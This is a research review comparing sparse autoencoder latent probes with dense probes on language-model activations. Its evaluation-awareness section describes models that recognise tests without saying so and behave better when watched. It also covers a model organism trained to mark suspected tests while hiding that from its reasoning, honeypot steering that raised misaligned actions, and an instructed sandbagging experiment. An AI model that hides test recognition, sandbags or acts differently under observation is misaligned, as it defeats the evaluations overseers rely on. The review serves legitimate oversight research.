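### A result in favour of SAE latents

Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, found that probes on SAE latents generally did better than dense ones. They tested Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters on tasks such as detecting jailbreaks, harmful prompts and toxic text in several languages. They summed each latent's activation over all tokens and converted the total to 1 if it exceeded 1 and to 0 otherwise. They then trained a logistic regression with an L2 penalty on all the latents in the dictionary. The inputs are easy to describe,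 because each indicates whether a latent was noticeably active in the text, but the weights are dense.

In the toxic-text test with different amounts of training data, this method had F1 scores of 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.80 to 0.85 for the dense baseline and 0.75 to 0.80 for probes on a few latents with large class-mean differences. The dense baseline used only the last token, while the SAE probe used all of them. The study had no attention-pooled baseline, so the SAE probe's advantage could come from using the whole text.

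Kantamneni and colleagues tried the same on-or-off conversion after max-pooling, and it made their SAE probes worse. Lamsiyah and colleagues argue that the two studies need not contradict each other, because the studies differ in how they combine tokens, which latents they use, how they train the classifier and what they compare it with. Lamsiyah and colleagues also caution against attributing the disagreement to pooling alone, since both studies tested pooling.

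Gallifant and colleagues also trained probes in one language and tested them in another. F1 fell by 15 to 20% when probes trained on English were tested on Spanish, Russian or German. This is a milder failure than the living room latent's, perhaps because a probe on the whole dictionary can use both language-specific and general latents. But their comparison of selection methods in this test gives some support to sparsity. Using all the latents produced the best individual scores, but using only the top 10, 20 or 50 gave a higher average F1 and less variation. The full set did especially badly when they trained on German and tested on Chinese.

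### Newer SAEs

A better SAE might make sparse probes more competitive. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight designs published between October 2023 and December 2024 and found a slight improvement over time that was not statistically significant.

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) found clearer differences. Its sparse probing score is the accuracy of probes on the one, two or five latents whose mean activations differ most between classes. The paper focuses on one latent, since a single latent per concept is easiest for people to interpret. Among more than 200 SAEs of seven designs, Matryoshka SAEs did best on this score and several others at typical levels of sparsity. A Matryoshka SAE contains nested dictionaries, and each smaller one must reconstruct the activations using only its own latents. This encourages the SAE to keep general concepts instead of breaking them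 all into specific ones.

Matryoshka SAEs were designed partly to reduce feature absorption, which could also hurt sparse probes under distribution shift. Because every pig is a mammal, an SAE can use fewer active latents by learning one for "pig" and another for "mammal, except pigs". Suppose a probe for mammals uses only the second latent, which is never active on non-mammals. The probe's AUROC is 0.975 if pigs make up 5% of the mammals in the training data, but falls to 0.75 if they make up half the mammals in new data, even though the latent behaves as before. A dense probe on the same latents could also give weight to "pig" if the training data contained enough pigs.

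SAEBench's original probing score used only five datasets. A later version uses the 113 tasks and fits L1-regularised probes. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) tested both versions on an SAE with about 65,000 latents. On the 113 tasks, probes using one latent averaged 76.3% accuracy, and probes using five averaged 80.0%. One of the SAEs in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) had similar accuracy on the same tasks, at 76.5% with one latent and 81.0% with five. Its AUROC was 0.791 with one latent and 0.859 with five.

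Chanin found the 113-task score the most reliable measure in the audit. In the one-latent test, the score varied so little across random seeds that a difference of 0.4 percentage points between two SAEs is meaningful, whereas the original five datasets require a difference of 3.5 points. But the score did not reliably separate variants of the same design, so small reported gains from new SAEs may not mean much.

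### High scores without the true features

The true features of a real language model are unknown, so Chanin also trained SAEs on artificial activations built from known features. Probes on 16 latents detected individual features with over 99% accuracy for nearly every SAE. Yet the average similarity between the SAEs' directions and the true ones ranged from 0.56 to 0.79, where 1 is a perfect match. A sparse probe can therefore detect a feature almost perfectly even when its latents match the true features only roughly.

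*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found something similar in SAEs whose encoder or decoder was frozen at its random starting values while the rest was trained. Probes on their top five latents did only 3% to 8% worse than probes on fully trained SAEs. Most of the score on this test therefore doesn't require the SAE to have learned meaningful directions in both the encoder and the decoder.

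Artificial data can also show whether dense probes do better only because real concepts are spread out. In *SynthSAEBench* (2026), every concept is a single direction, which should suit a sparse probe best. Dense L2-regularised probes still detected the features with an average F1 of 0.974, compared with about 0.88 for the best SAE design. Here the SAE's failure to recover the features cleanly must explain much of the gap. However, the dense probes had labels for two million activations, far more than most researchers could collect for a real concept.

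### Sparse weights or a different basis?

In the main comparison by Kantamneni and colleagues, the dense probe reads the residual stream, while the sparse probe reads SAE latents and has a limit on its number of weights. A gap between them could come from either difference.

| | Residual stream | SAE latents |
|---|---|---|
| Dense weights | Baselines in both studies | Gallifant and colleagues |
| Sparse weights | Neither study | Kantamneni and colleagues |

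We would learn little from the missing combination, because the residual stream has no privileged basis. It would be more useful to fit L1- and L2-regularised probes to the same latents and compare them on shifted data, but none of these studies reports that comparison. In their work on hallucination, Cavus and colleagues fitted probes with both penalties to the same neurons, but they compared which neurons the probes relied on, not how well the probes transferred.

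Two results come close to isolating the effect of sparsity. When Kantamneni and colleagues raised k, the number of latents a probe could use, while keeping the SAE the same, AUROC rose on nearly every task, so limiting the number of weights lowers AUROC on familiar data. The multilingual averages from Gallifant and colleagues suggest that a limit may help on unfamiliar data, but their probes on all latents also used the on-or-off conversion. Kantamneni and colleagues add that even latents that perfectly matched the features the model uses might give sparse probes only a mild advantage.

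## What do probes for evaluation awareness detect, and would sparsity help?

Evaluation awareness is a model's internal distinction between being tested and being used. A model that makes this distinction could behave well in safety tests and worse with real users, so developers want to know when it recognises a test. Reading what the model writes isn't enough, because it can recognise a test without saying so. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites tests of two Claude models by the UK AI Security Institute. When the testers asked after an interaction whether it had been an evaluation, Opus 4.6 recognised 45.5% of evaluations, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But it mentioned being tested unprompted in only 2.3% of cases, down from 11.0%. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that its Mythos 5 model also shows significant evaluation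 awareness and doesn't always put it into words.

Asking the model whether it is being tested also has a drawback, because the question itself suggests a test. A probe avoids this but needs labelled examples, usually benchmark questions and messages from real users. The two sets also differ in format, topic and style, and a probe could learn any of these differences instead.

### Directions from contrasting answers

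*Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) built mean-difference probes for Llama 3.3 70B. Each training example is a question with two options and an answer already filled in. In the Simple Contrastive dataset, one version of each example answers "Yes" to a question such as whether the model is undergoing an evaluation, and the other answers "No". The probe's direction is the difference between the two groups' average activations at the answer. Five datasets, one of them used in two ways, gave six directions at each of the model's 80 layers, or 480 probes.

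To score a new prompt, they projected each token's activation onto the direction and averaged the results. They tested the probes on prompts from benchmarks and from real use, and kept the best layer for each direction. The best of the six probes had an AUROC of 0.829 and the worst 0.642.

| Training data | What the direction contrasts | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Situational Awareness Dataset | Right and wrong answers about whether a prompt comes from testing or deployment | 0.829 |
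| Simple Contrastive | "Yes" and "No" to questions about being tested | 0.816 |
| Truthful Statements | Answers to true-or-false questions about simple facts | 0.795 |
| Theory of Mind vs ShareGPT | Textbook reasoning questions and real user requests | 0.794 |

The first and third probes do surprisingly well. The first contrasts right answers with wrong ones. If the right answer is "testing" about as often as "deployment", the contrast mostly cancels out the distinction the probe is meant to measure. The third was built from questions that have nothing to do with testing, yet it scores only 0.02 below Simple Contrastive. Both probes may respond to something else more common in benchmarks, such as a question with one correct answer.

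Nguyen and colleagues chose Simple Contrastive for their further tests because it transferred best to other datasets. As controls, they scored random directions (AUROC 0.517), prompt length (0.584) and the number of special characters in the prompt (0.598), and concluded that the probe doesn't rely on spurious correlations. But these controls rule out only two simple cues, each on its own. The comparison with random directions also favored the probe, because the researchers picked the probe's layer using the same test prompts and tried random directions only at that layer.

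Their own inspection of the scores suggested that the probe was responding to format. Prompts that it classified as tests were often more structured, and it also classified some requests from the deployment data as tests, such as one to find the three least common values in a list of numbers.

Nguyen and colleagues then applied the probe to four datasets that other researchers use to test models for deception. It classified 100% of the insider-trading prompts as tests, 94% of the sandbagging prompts, 81% of the role-playing prompts and 37% of the prompts from the AI Liar dataset. They take this as a sign that many safety tests already look artificial to the model. Format could explain part of the pattern, since the sandbagging prompts are multiple-choice questions with instructions to put the answer in tags, while the AI Liar prompts are short descriptions of a situation in ordinary prose.

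### Separating format from context

Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, tested this explanation with four groups of prompts that combine two formats with two contexts:

| | Evaluation | Deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark format | Questions from three standard benchmarks | User messages rewritten as benchmark questions |
| Free-form | Opening lines from a dialogue-reasoning dataset | User messages from ShareGPT |

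Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, sorted the user messages by the kind of reasoning they needed, then rewrote the suitable ones as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems that did not mention a test.

The benchmark questions originally had a median length of 248 characters, compared with 113 for the user messages. Devbunova therefore divided the benchmark questions into 30 length bands and sampled the same number of user messages from each band, which left 1,076 prompts in each group. DeepSeek-V3 had also mistakenly filled in an answer in some of the rewritten questions. Removing these answers raised the share of multiple-choice rewrites that the probe classified as evaluations from 55–70% to 94–95%, so the answers had been hiding part of the effect of format.

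The probes were L2-regularised logistic regressions on the last token's activations in Llama 3.1 8B. A standard probe was trained only on ordinary benchmark questions and ordinary user messages. A paired probe was trained on all four groups, so format no longer predicted the label. The table shows the percentage of prompts that each probe classified as evaluations at layer 24.

| Prompts | Standard probe | Paired probe |
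|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8 | 98.5 |
| Opening lines of dialogues | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| User messages | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| User messages in benchmark format | 94.5 | 7.2 |

When the four groups were weighted equally, the standard probe was right 51% of the time, no better than guessing, and the paired probe was right 98% of the time. The other layers gave similar results. Style mattered much less than structure, since when DeepSeek-V3 rewrote the user messages in an academic tone but left them free-form, the standard probe classified almost none of them as evaluations.

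The standard probe clearly learned format, but it is less clear that the paired probe learned context. Devbunova tested the paired probe on new prompts from the same four sources, so it could be recognising the dialogue dataset's opening lines, or the subjects that benchmark questions cover, without representing anything about testing. Scoring it on a conversational test absent from its training data would help to separate these possibilities. Neither probe classified any prompt from the safety benchmarks AdvBench or HarmBench as an evaluation. Most of these prompts look like requests that a user might send.

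The labels are also a problem because they record where a prompt came from, not whether the model represents it as a test. A user's question with four lettered options added looks like an exam question. If Llama represents it as one, a probe that classifies it as an evaluation is right about the model, and the label is wrong. Similarly, a single line of dialogue gives a model little evidence that it is being tested. Format can therefore be spuriously correlated with whether a prompt is really a test and still be part of the evidence the model uses.

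### A model that marks the tests it recognises

Donnelly and colleagues tried to get labels from the model itself by building a model organism, a model trained to have a particular property so that researchers can study it. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 synthetic documents describing a fictional series of models, called X100, that add the symbol § to their answers whenever they believe they are being evaluated. Further training taught the model to stop discussing evaluations and the symbol in its reasoning while still adding the symbol to its answers. When the system prompt identifies the model as an X100 model, the presence or absence of § in its answer to a prompt serves as that prompt's label.

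The symbol appeared in 99.7% of answers on MMLU, which has a conspicuous multiple-choice format, and in 14.8% of answers to real user messages from the WildChat dataset. It rarely appeared on harmful requests. Across prompts, it correlated with the original model's remarks that a question looked like a test question (Kendall's τ of 0.42), but not with its remarks that the user seemed to be testing it (−0.09). This supports the idea that format is part of how the model recognises tests. However, training may have strengthened the link, because the examples with the symbol came from benchmarks and those without it came from WildChat.

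The symbol responds to more than format, though. On HarmBench, its rate rose from 5.0% to 94.3% when the system prompt stated that the model was being evaluated. When the prompt stated that the model wasn't being evaluated, the rate fell below 1% on every dataset in the comparison.

They then tested ten dense probes, all trained on the original Qwen model, which had never learned what the symbol means. Four were mean-difference directions from pairs of statements such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator". The other six came from passages where the original model remarked in its reasoning that it might be facing a test. Three of these were mass-mean probes and three were classifiers, and they differed in which kind of remark counted as a positive example.

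The probes worked best just before the model began to reason. The table shows the AUROC at that point for the best probe, which was a mass-mean probe that counted both kinds of remark, and for a direction built from 16 pairs of statements.

| Test set | Best probe | 16 pairs of statements |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 0.794 | 0.477 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) | 0.850 | 0.931 |
| EvalAwareBench (harmful requests with hints of a test) | 0.512 | 0.494 |
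| Triggers (agent tasks with hints of a test) | 0.527 | 0.443 |
| Median | 0.661 | 0.485 |

The high scores on BIG-Bench Hard mean little because the first word of each prompt, either "Answer" or "Make", predicts the symbol on its own with an AUROC of 0.973. The only remaining clear success was on WildChat, and performance was at chance on the two datasets meant to contain subtler hints. All four directions built from statements scored below chance on WildChat.

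Donnelly and colleagues also scored 12 neutral directions to see how well an irrelevant probe could do. For each test set they took the 95th percentile of the neutral scores, and the median of these values was 0.692, higher than the best probe's 0.661. This comparison is strict because different neutral directions may have done well on different test sets. One of the ten probes reached a median of 0.687 at the first token of the user's message. The model had processed only that one token of the request, so the score can't reflect an understanding of the request.

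Adding the direction from the 16 pairs to the activations at six layers raised the rate of the symbol on WildChat from 14.8% to 37.5%, and subtracting it lowered the rate to 0.9%. As a detector on the same prompts, the direction had an AUROC of 0.477, close to chance. A direction can therefore influence a behaviour even if its natural variation doesn't predict when the behaviour occurs.

The Jacobian lens gave the best result, and a person can read its output, though it isn't sparse in neurons or latents. It estimates which words an activation will make the model more likely to produce later. Donnelly and colleagues compared the probabilities it gave to words such as "benchmark" and "exam" with those it gave to words such as "customer" and "deployed". The median AUROC was 0.717, with 0.821 on WildChat and 0.516 on Triggers. They chose this readout as the best of 22, so its lead over the probes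 may be partly luck.

### Sparse readouts in practice

No published study seems to compare sparse and dense probes for evaluation awareness on the same prompts. The closest thing to a sparse probe is in Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*. Anthropic trained an SAE on the model's middle layer. It then compared an early and a final version of the model on honeypots, which are prompts that tempt the model to misbehave, and looked for latents that had become more active during the later stages of training.

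Four latents stood out, labelled "fake or suspicious content", "fictional content and entities", "machine-generated text" and "rationalism and AI safety". Anthropic used each latent's average activation as a score, and also tried the sum of all four. The sum works like a 4-sparse probe with equal weights, except that Anthropic didn't use labelled examples to choose the latents or set the weights.

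The test used ten responses to each of 100 honeypot prompts from an earlier version of the model. The latents modestly separated responses that mentioned a test from those that didn't, but they could have been reacting to the mention itself. With the prompts alone, the separation was weaker but still above chance. Among responses that didn't mention a test, the latents weakly predicted which ones were misaligned. Anthropic concludes that the latents explain only a small part of the variation in either case. It didn't score any dense direction on the same task, so the weak results could come from using only four latents, from choosing them without labels, or from the difficulty of the task.

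The labels also leave unclear what these latents detect. A request for help with a fantasy novel would probably activate "fictional content and entities", even though the user isn't testing the model. On the honeypots, the ten latents that became most active also included ones for structured document formatting and for colons after field names in JSON, a common data format. An automatic method that kept the top ten would have included these latents, whereas Anthropic's researchers used their judgement to choose others.

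Anthropic suppressed ten latents and four dense directions, one at a time, on the 100 honeypot prompts. Each reduced how often the model mentioned being tested. Some raised the rate of misaligned actions from zero to as much as 8% or 9%, while suppressing random latents never did. In a separate set of simulated conversations, steering with one latent and with one dense direction each increased several kinds of bad behaviour. Neither type was clearly better, and the comparison was uneven because Anthropic used the same steering strength for all the latents but let it vary for the dense directions. Hua notes in *Tim Hua's Shortform* that in a later model, Opus 4.5, steering with both types still reduced mentions of testing but had little effect on misalignment.

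Nguyen and colleagues also compared dense probes with SAE latents on a model they had instructed to fail a test of dangerous knowledge. The instruction cut its accuracy from 58.6% to 15.6%. Steering with their dense probes recovered less than 5% of this loss, while the best SAE latent recovered 25%, bringing accuracy to about 26%. Guessing would score about 25% on these four-option questions, a recovery of 22%, and a latent for Japanese emoticons also recovered 22%. Steering with latents may therefore have disrupted the model's deliberate wrong answers without changing whether it believed it was being tested. A sentence telling the model that it was deployed and not under evaluation recovered 83%.

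### What sparsity would do with a format confound

A small example shows how a sparse probe would cope with the problem that Devbunova found. Suppose a probe can read two features, one that tracks format and one that tracks context. In the training data, the average values of the format feature for evaluation and deployment prompts differ by 3 standard deviations, and those of the context feature by 1. The noise in the two features is normally distributed and independent. With weights w and class differences δ, in units of the noise, a probe's AUROC is

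AUROC = Φ(Σⱼ wⱼδⱼ / √(2 Σⱼ wⱼ²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A 1-sparse probe picks the format feature, because it has the larger difference, and scores Φ(3/√2), or 0.98. The best dense probe weights each feature by its difference, so its weights are 3 and 1, and it scores 0.99.

Holding format constant gives the format feature the same average in both classes but leaves its noise. The sparse probe then falls to 0.50 and the dense probe to 0.59, so neither is useful as a monitor. The dense probe still detects some context, but its large weight on format now adds only noise.

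If the two strengths are swapped, so that context separates the training classes by 3 and format by 1, the sparse probe selects context instead. If the link between format and context then reverses in the test data, the sparse probe's AUROC stays at 0.98, while the dense probe's falls to 0.96 because it also uses format. The table gives the AUROC for all the combinations.

| Stronger feature in training | Format in the test data | 1-sparse probe | Dense probe |
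|---|---|---|---|
| Format | As in training | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Format | Held constant | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Format | Reversed | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Context | As in training | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Context | Held constant | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Context | Reversed | 0.98 | 0.96 |

Devbunova's standard probe looks much more like the first case, since it followed format almost every time the two conflicted. A sparse probe trained on the same prompts would probably have done no better, and might have lost whatever information about context the dense probe kept. Adding a few more units might not help either, because ranking units by class-mean difference tends to select similar ones, here perhaps latents for lettered options, colons and numbered lists. This may be one reason sparse probes for harmful requests transferred worse than dense ones in one comparison.

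Changing the data works better in the example. If each format makes up half of each class, as in paired training, the format feature no longer predicts the label. Both probes then rely on context alone and score 0.76, the highest score that a difference of 1 standard deviation allows. A reader who replied to Hua proposed going further by turning each real user request into a test that imitates it as closely as possible, so that the two differ in little except whether someone is testing the model. Hua thought current open-weight models probably couldn't detect such subtle differences.

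Sparsity therefore favours whichever feature is stronger in the training data, whether or not it is the one the researcher wants. The sparse probe's training score is 0.98 in both cases, so researchers can't use it to tell them apart.

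## Does a readable probe help people find errors in their data?

Researchers can look at the units a sparse probe uses and judge whether it relies on the concept or on the format of the prompts. That could make a sparse probe worth using even when a dense probe is more accurate. Researchers have found real flaws in datasets this way, but in several cases a dense probe reveals the same flaws. The automatic descriptions of latents are also often wrong or too broad.

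### Flaws found by reading latents

Smith and colleagues found a flaw in their data while preparing to compare probes for harmful requests. In an early version, one of the latents that best separated the harmless Alpaca prompts from the harmful HarmBench prompts seemed to be one for question marks. The Alpaca prompts included questions, but the HarmBench prompts were all instructions, so a probe could have scored well by treating questions as harmless. The team doubts it would have noticed this with dense probes alone without reading through the prompts.

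Bricken and colleagues found a latent with a large negative weight in Anthropic's bioweapons classifier, so its activity counted as evidence that a prompt was harmless. The latent was active on instructions about academic formatting, such as a word count or italic headings. In three of the synthetic datasets, it was active on 10% to 15% of prompts, most of them harmless. Tests on altered prompts confirmed that the latent influenced the classifier. When the team removed it and retrained the classifier, performance fell on several synthetic datasets but not on the prompts written by people, as one would expect if the pattern came from how the synthetic data was made.

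Kantamneni and colleagues looked at the best single latent for each of their 113 tasks. One of these latents distinguished ChatGPT's writing from human writing with an AUROC of 0.82, but it was active mainly on full stops and other punctuation. The AI texts more often ended in a full stop, while the human texts more often ended in a space. The probes read only the last token, so they could use this difference to classify the texts.

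Another latent separated each of three news topics from the rest with an AUROC of about 0.99. A latent's activation is a single number, so it can be highest for one topic and lowest for a second, but it can't also separate a third from both. The classes must therefore have differed in something besides topic, and Kantamneni and colleagues concluded that the latent tracked text length.

Such a pattern isn't always clearly a flaw. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) examined detectors that recognised AI-written peer reviews almost perfectly. One influential latent was active on double colons after bold headings, which occurred in 54,293 reviews by GPT-4o and 11 by people. Another, for a closing bracket followed by a full stop, was active in 45,779 human reviews and 30 AI ones. Dugan and colleagues argue that if a model formats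 its text this way in every context, the habit is legitimate evidence of AI writing. An auditor can read the latents to see what the detector relies on, but still has to decide whether that belongs to the concept.

### Wrong labels in a grammar dataset

The best case for a very sparse probe comes from CoLA, a widely used collection of English sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that seemed to be active on ungrammatical text and had an AUROC of 0.76. It was also active on some sentences labelled grammatical, and many of these looked ungrammatical, such as "An example of these substances be tobacco."

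To check the labels, the researchers had three language models judge 1,000 sentences and took the majority verdict. By this standard, 25% of the labels were wrong. An earlier check by native speakers had found 13% disagreement. The researchers then compared three probes trained on the original labels: the single latent, a probe on 128 latents and a dense probe on the raw activations. On the sentences with wrong labels, the single latent was the most accurate, the 128-latent probe was second and the dense probe was well behind.

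This is an advantage of extreme sparsity, because a probe with one input has little room to learn the annotators' mistakes. But the three probes and the original labels were about equally accurate when measured against the majority verdict on all the sentences. A probe that is right more often than the others where the labels are wrong must therefore also make more errors where the labels are right.

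Suppose a researcher flags every sentence where the probe's output differs from the label. Each correct flag is a sentence that the probe gets right and the label gets wrong, and each false alarm is the reverse. Therefore

accuracy of probe − accuracy of labels = (correct flags − false alarms) / number of sentences

When a probe is exactly as accurate as the labels, half its flags are correct. Suppose 250 of 1,000 sentences are wrongly labelled. A single latent that is right on 60% of those 250 produces 150 correct flags and 150 false alarms, while a dense probe that is right on 30% produces 75 of each. The latent would catch twice as many bad labels, but half the flags a person checked would be false alarms with either probe.

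The three models' verdicts are also open to doubt. They counted "Gilgamesh wanted to seduce Ishtar, and seduce Ishtar he did" as ungrammatical, although it is good English and only unusual. The latent was strongly active on it too. If both the models and the latent respond to rare constructions, they will agree more often than they should. The dense probe's poor result fits this explanation. If the wrong labels were random, a probe with enough training data would be mostly unaffected by them and do well on new mislabelled sentences. The dense probe's failure suggests that some of the "errors" follow a consistent standard of grammaticality that differs from the models'.

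### What a dense probe can find

Kantamneni and colleagues found that they could have discovered both problems without latents. For CoLA, they listed the sentences labelled grammatical that the dense probe most confidently classified as ungrammatical. Most of these sentences were ungrammatical, and the list included the one about tobacco. For AI-written text, they ran the dense probe over 2.8 million tokens of ordinary text, and the highest-scoring tokens were mainly punctuation. Smith and colleagues expect this method would have worked on their data too.

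Anthropic's comparison was more favourable to latents. Bricken and colleagues inspected the individual raw activations with the largest weights, which gave much weaker leads than the academic-formatting latent. But the residual stream has no privileged basis, so a fairer baseline is to read the texts that the whole probe scores highest, and they didn't try that.

Latents still have some practical advantages. The public website Neuronpedia lists descriptions and example texts for many SAEs, so a researcher can look up a latent in minutes. Latents can also help separate several flaws in a dataset. Suppose the harmful prompts lack question marks and also tend to end in a bracket. A dense probe gives one ranking of texts, in which the stronger pattern may hide the weaker one, so the researcher might have to fix the first problem and retrain before noticing the second. A list of latents can show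 both at once. These advantages are plausible, but none of these studies measured how much time latents save or how many extra flaws they reveal.

Latents have a clearer advantage when there are no labels to train a probe on. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) looked for pairs of latents that occur together unusually often but have dissimilar descriptions. In 10,000 examples used to fine-tune the model Tulu 3, latents for mathematics, lists and mathematical typesetting in the prompts often occurred with a latent for "hope" in the responses. Many answers to maths problems contained the phrase "I hope it is correct". Tulu 3 had learned to use the phrase, and sometimes did so on programming questions as well. A language model that read the same data in batches did not find the pattern.

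*UNMASK* (2026) finds candidate patterns without latents or a probe. A language model reads batches of training texts and proposes surface patterns that shouldn't matter for the task, each with a short program that checks whether a text has the pattern. This should suit flaws such as question marks or final full stops. The researcher can also rely on the program itself, whereas a latent's description may not match what the latent does.

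### How accurate are the descriptions?

The latent for places in Italy that was labelled as names of researchers is not the only poorly described one. Kantamneni and colleagues found another that recognised places in the United Kingdom with an AUROC of 0.978, but its description was information about "professional roles, locations, and organizations". The automatic description of the punctuation latent was "statistical or numerical data and measurements". Anyone who read only that description would have missed the flaw, which the researchers found by looking at the text on which the latent was active.

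To test a description, researchers commonly ask a language model to predict from it how active the latent will be on new texts, then correlate the predictions with the actual activations. Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, show that a high score on this test can hide serious errors. Two of their own measures are especially relevant to probes. Clarity tests whether texts written from the description activate the unit more than ordinary texts do:

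clarity = |2 × AUROC − 1|

Purity tests whether the texts that activate the unit most strongly contain the concept. A unit described as "belt" had low clarity because it responded to "under someone's belt", so most texts about belts didn't activate it. Among neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, the 10% with the best scores on the standard test had only slightly better clarity than average and worse purity. For a probe, low purity means a unit with a sensible description may also respond to something unrelated.

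SAE latents often fail to match even a concept as simple as a word's first letter. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) searched 36 SAEs for a latent matching each of the 26 letters. Only 5% of the latents closely matched the words beginning with their letter. In 55% of cases, the latent was active on nearly all of those words, but it was active on 2.7 times as many words in total, roughly those with the letter near the start. Ordinary held-out scores did not reveal the difference.

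A latent can also miss texts that fit its apparent meaning. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, gave a language model examples that activated a latent and asked for similar texts, without describing the latent. Of 1,347 latents with high interpretability scores, 82 were active on at most half of the new texts. To check that the new texts were similar to the examples, people rated some of them without knowing which had activated the latent. They judged 79% of the texts that failed to activate it indistinguishable from the original examples, compared with 83% of those that did.

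That is only 6% of the latents, but the study had already excluded most latents in this SAE because they were too rare or did not respond reliably to short extracts. In preliminary tests, adding automatic descriptions to the examples made the new texts less likely to activate the latent. Tian and colleagues think this is because some descriptions are too general.

Filtering out poor descriptions helps somewhat. Dugan and colleagues had a language model rewrite documents to remove only the property that a latent's description named, then compared the change in the detector's output with the latent's importance. The rank correlation was between 0.69 and 0.81 on peer reviews, but only 0.36 to 0.62 on a more varied dataset. Keeping only the latents whose descriptions scored above 0.7 on a prediction test raised the correlation in all six comparisons. The rewriting also changed other latents,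 so the test doesn't isolate the effect of the named property. In an informal check of some descriptions, about half were almost perfect and the rest were too broad.

Descriptions seem to work best for narrow patterns such as a particular word or punctuation mark. Many dataset flaws are patterns like these, which may be why inspecting latents has worked as well as it has. For an abstract concept such as harmful intent, a reader has more reason to distrust the description and check the texts.

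### Do readers predict a classifier's errors better?

Researchers don't seem to have tested directly whether people who read a sparse probe's latents can predict its mistakes. The nearest evidence concerns whole text classifiers and uses language models in place of people. *ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) introduced this method for concept-based explanations because studies with enough human participants would be very expensive. A language model is given a description of the task, some of the classifier's predictions and a list of the concepts that influenced them, and then predicts the classifier's output on new texts.

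A follow-up, *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026), found that the explanations, including those based on SAE latents, made little difference. The study balanced the test texts so that the classifier was right on exactly half, which means a language model that always gave the correct answer would match the classifier 50% of the time. Without any explanation, given only the task description and class names, language models matched it more than 70% of the time on several datasets, so they made many of the same mistakes. Concept explanations added small gains for three of the four models, while the fourth showed the reverse pattern.

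The quality of the concepts sometimes made no difference to the average score. To explain predictions of "dentist", one method listed words such as "Scholarship" and "Professor", while an SAE listed "Dentistry" and "teeth". Both methods averaged 0.712 on that group of occupations. Explanations helped most with emotions that are easy to confuse, such as anger and annoyance, where the language models could rely less on their own ability to do the task.

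Replacing the class names with neutral labels was meant to stop the language models from doing that, but then an explanation that only named the predicted class did best, because it revealed what the neutral label stood for. It contained no information about how the classifier worked. These results show the weakness of the test as much as that of the explanations, and people might use the explanations differently than language models do.

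The studies with people are small. In Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026), *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, five PhD students spent half an hour with a tool that ranks latents by how often a news classifier is wrong on the articles that activate them. They found the rankings useful, but often couldn't tell from the short extracts whether the classifier or the label was wrong. *ConceptViz* (2025) tested a similar tool with 12 students and assessed how well it helped them understand latents and how easy it was to use. A more direct test would give one group a sparse probe's latents and another the texts that a dense probe scores highest, then ask both groups to predict each probe's errors on new prompts.

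## Does the model use the units that a sparse probe selects?

A probe can accurately predict a concept from units that the model doesn't use. The usual argument for simple probes is that they can't compute the concept themselves. A large probe could work out a word's part of speech from its spelling and context, but a probe with eight weights can do well only if the activations already contain that information in a simple form. Gurnee and colleagues made this argument for sparse probes on neurons, but it only addresses what the activations contain. Showing that the model uses them requires an intervention.

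### Control tasks

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measures how much a probe can learn by itself. Its probes use the representations of ELMo, an early language model, to assign each word one of 45 parts of speech. In the control task, each word in the vocabulary gets a random tag and keeps it in every sentence. A probe can do well on this task only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

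| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, weight matrix limited to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large network memorised random tags almost as well as it learned real ones, so its accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Limiting a probe's capacity reduced memorisation and barely lowered accuracy on real tags, which supports the argument for simple probes. But even the linear probe got 71% of the random tags right.

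Hewitt and Liang didn't test L1-regularised or k-sparse probes, which get extra capacity from choosing which units to use. There are roughly 10²⁹ ways to choose eight neurons from a large layer, so the choice gives the probe about 96 bits of freedom before it fits any weights. A control task for a sparse probe should therefore repeat the selection on the random labels as well as refit the weights, much as the study of invented citations did with shuffled labels.

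Selectivity also depends on the activations. On ELMo's second layer, the linear probe got only about 65% of the random tags right, probably because that layer makes individual words harder to identify. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the method because its own probe got 74% of the random tags right, which would make it the least selective in the study, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite.

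A random-label control is harder to design for prompts, because no probe can do better than chance on new prompts if each prompt gets its own random label. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) assigns the labels by position instead. Its probes predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's chain of thought (its written reasoning) will succeed, and success is more common for early positions. One control gives each position a fixed random label, and another shuffles the real labels within each position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat the second control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B, so they detected more than position.

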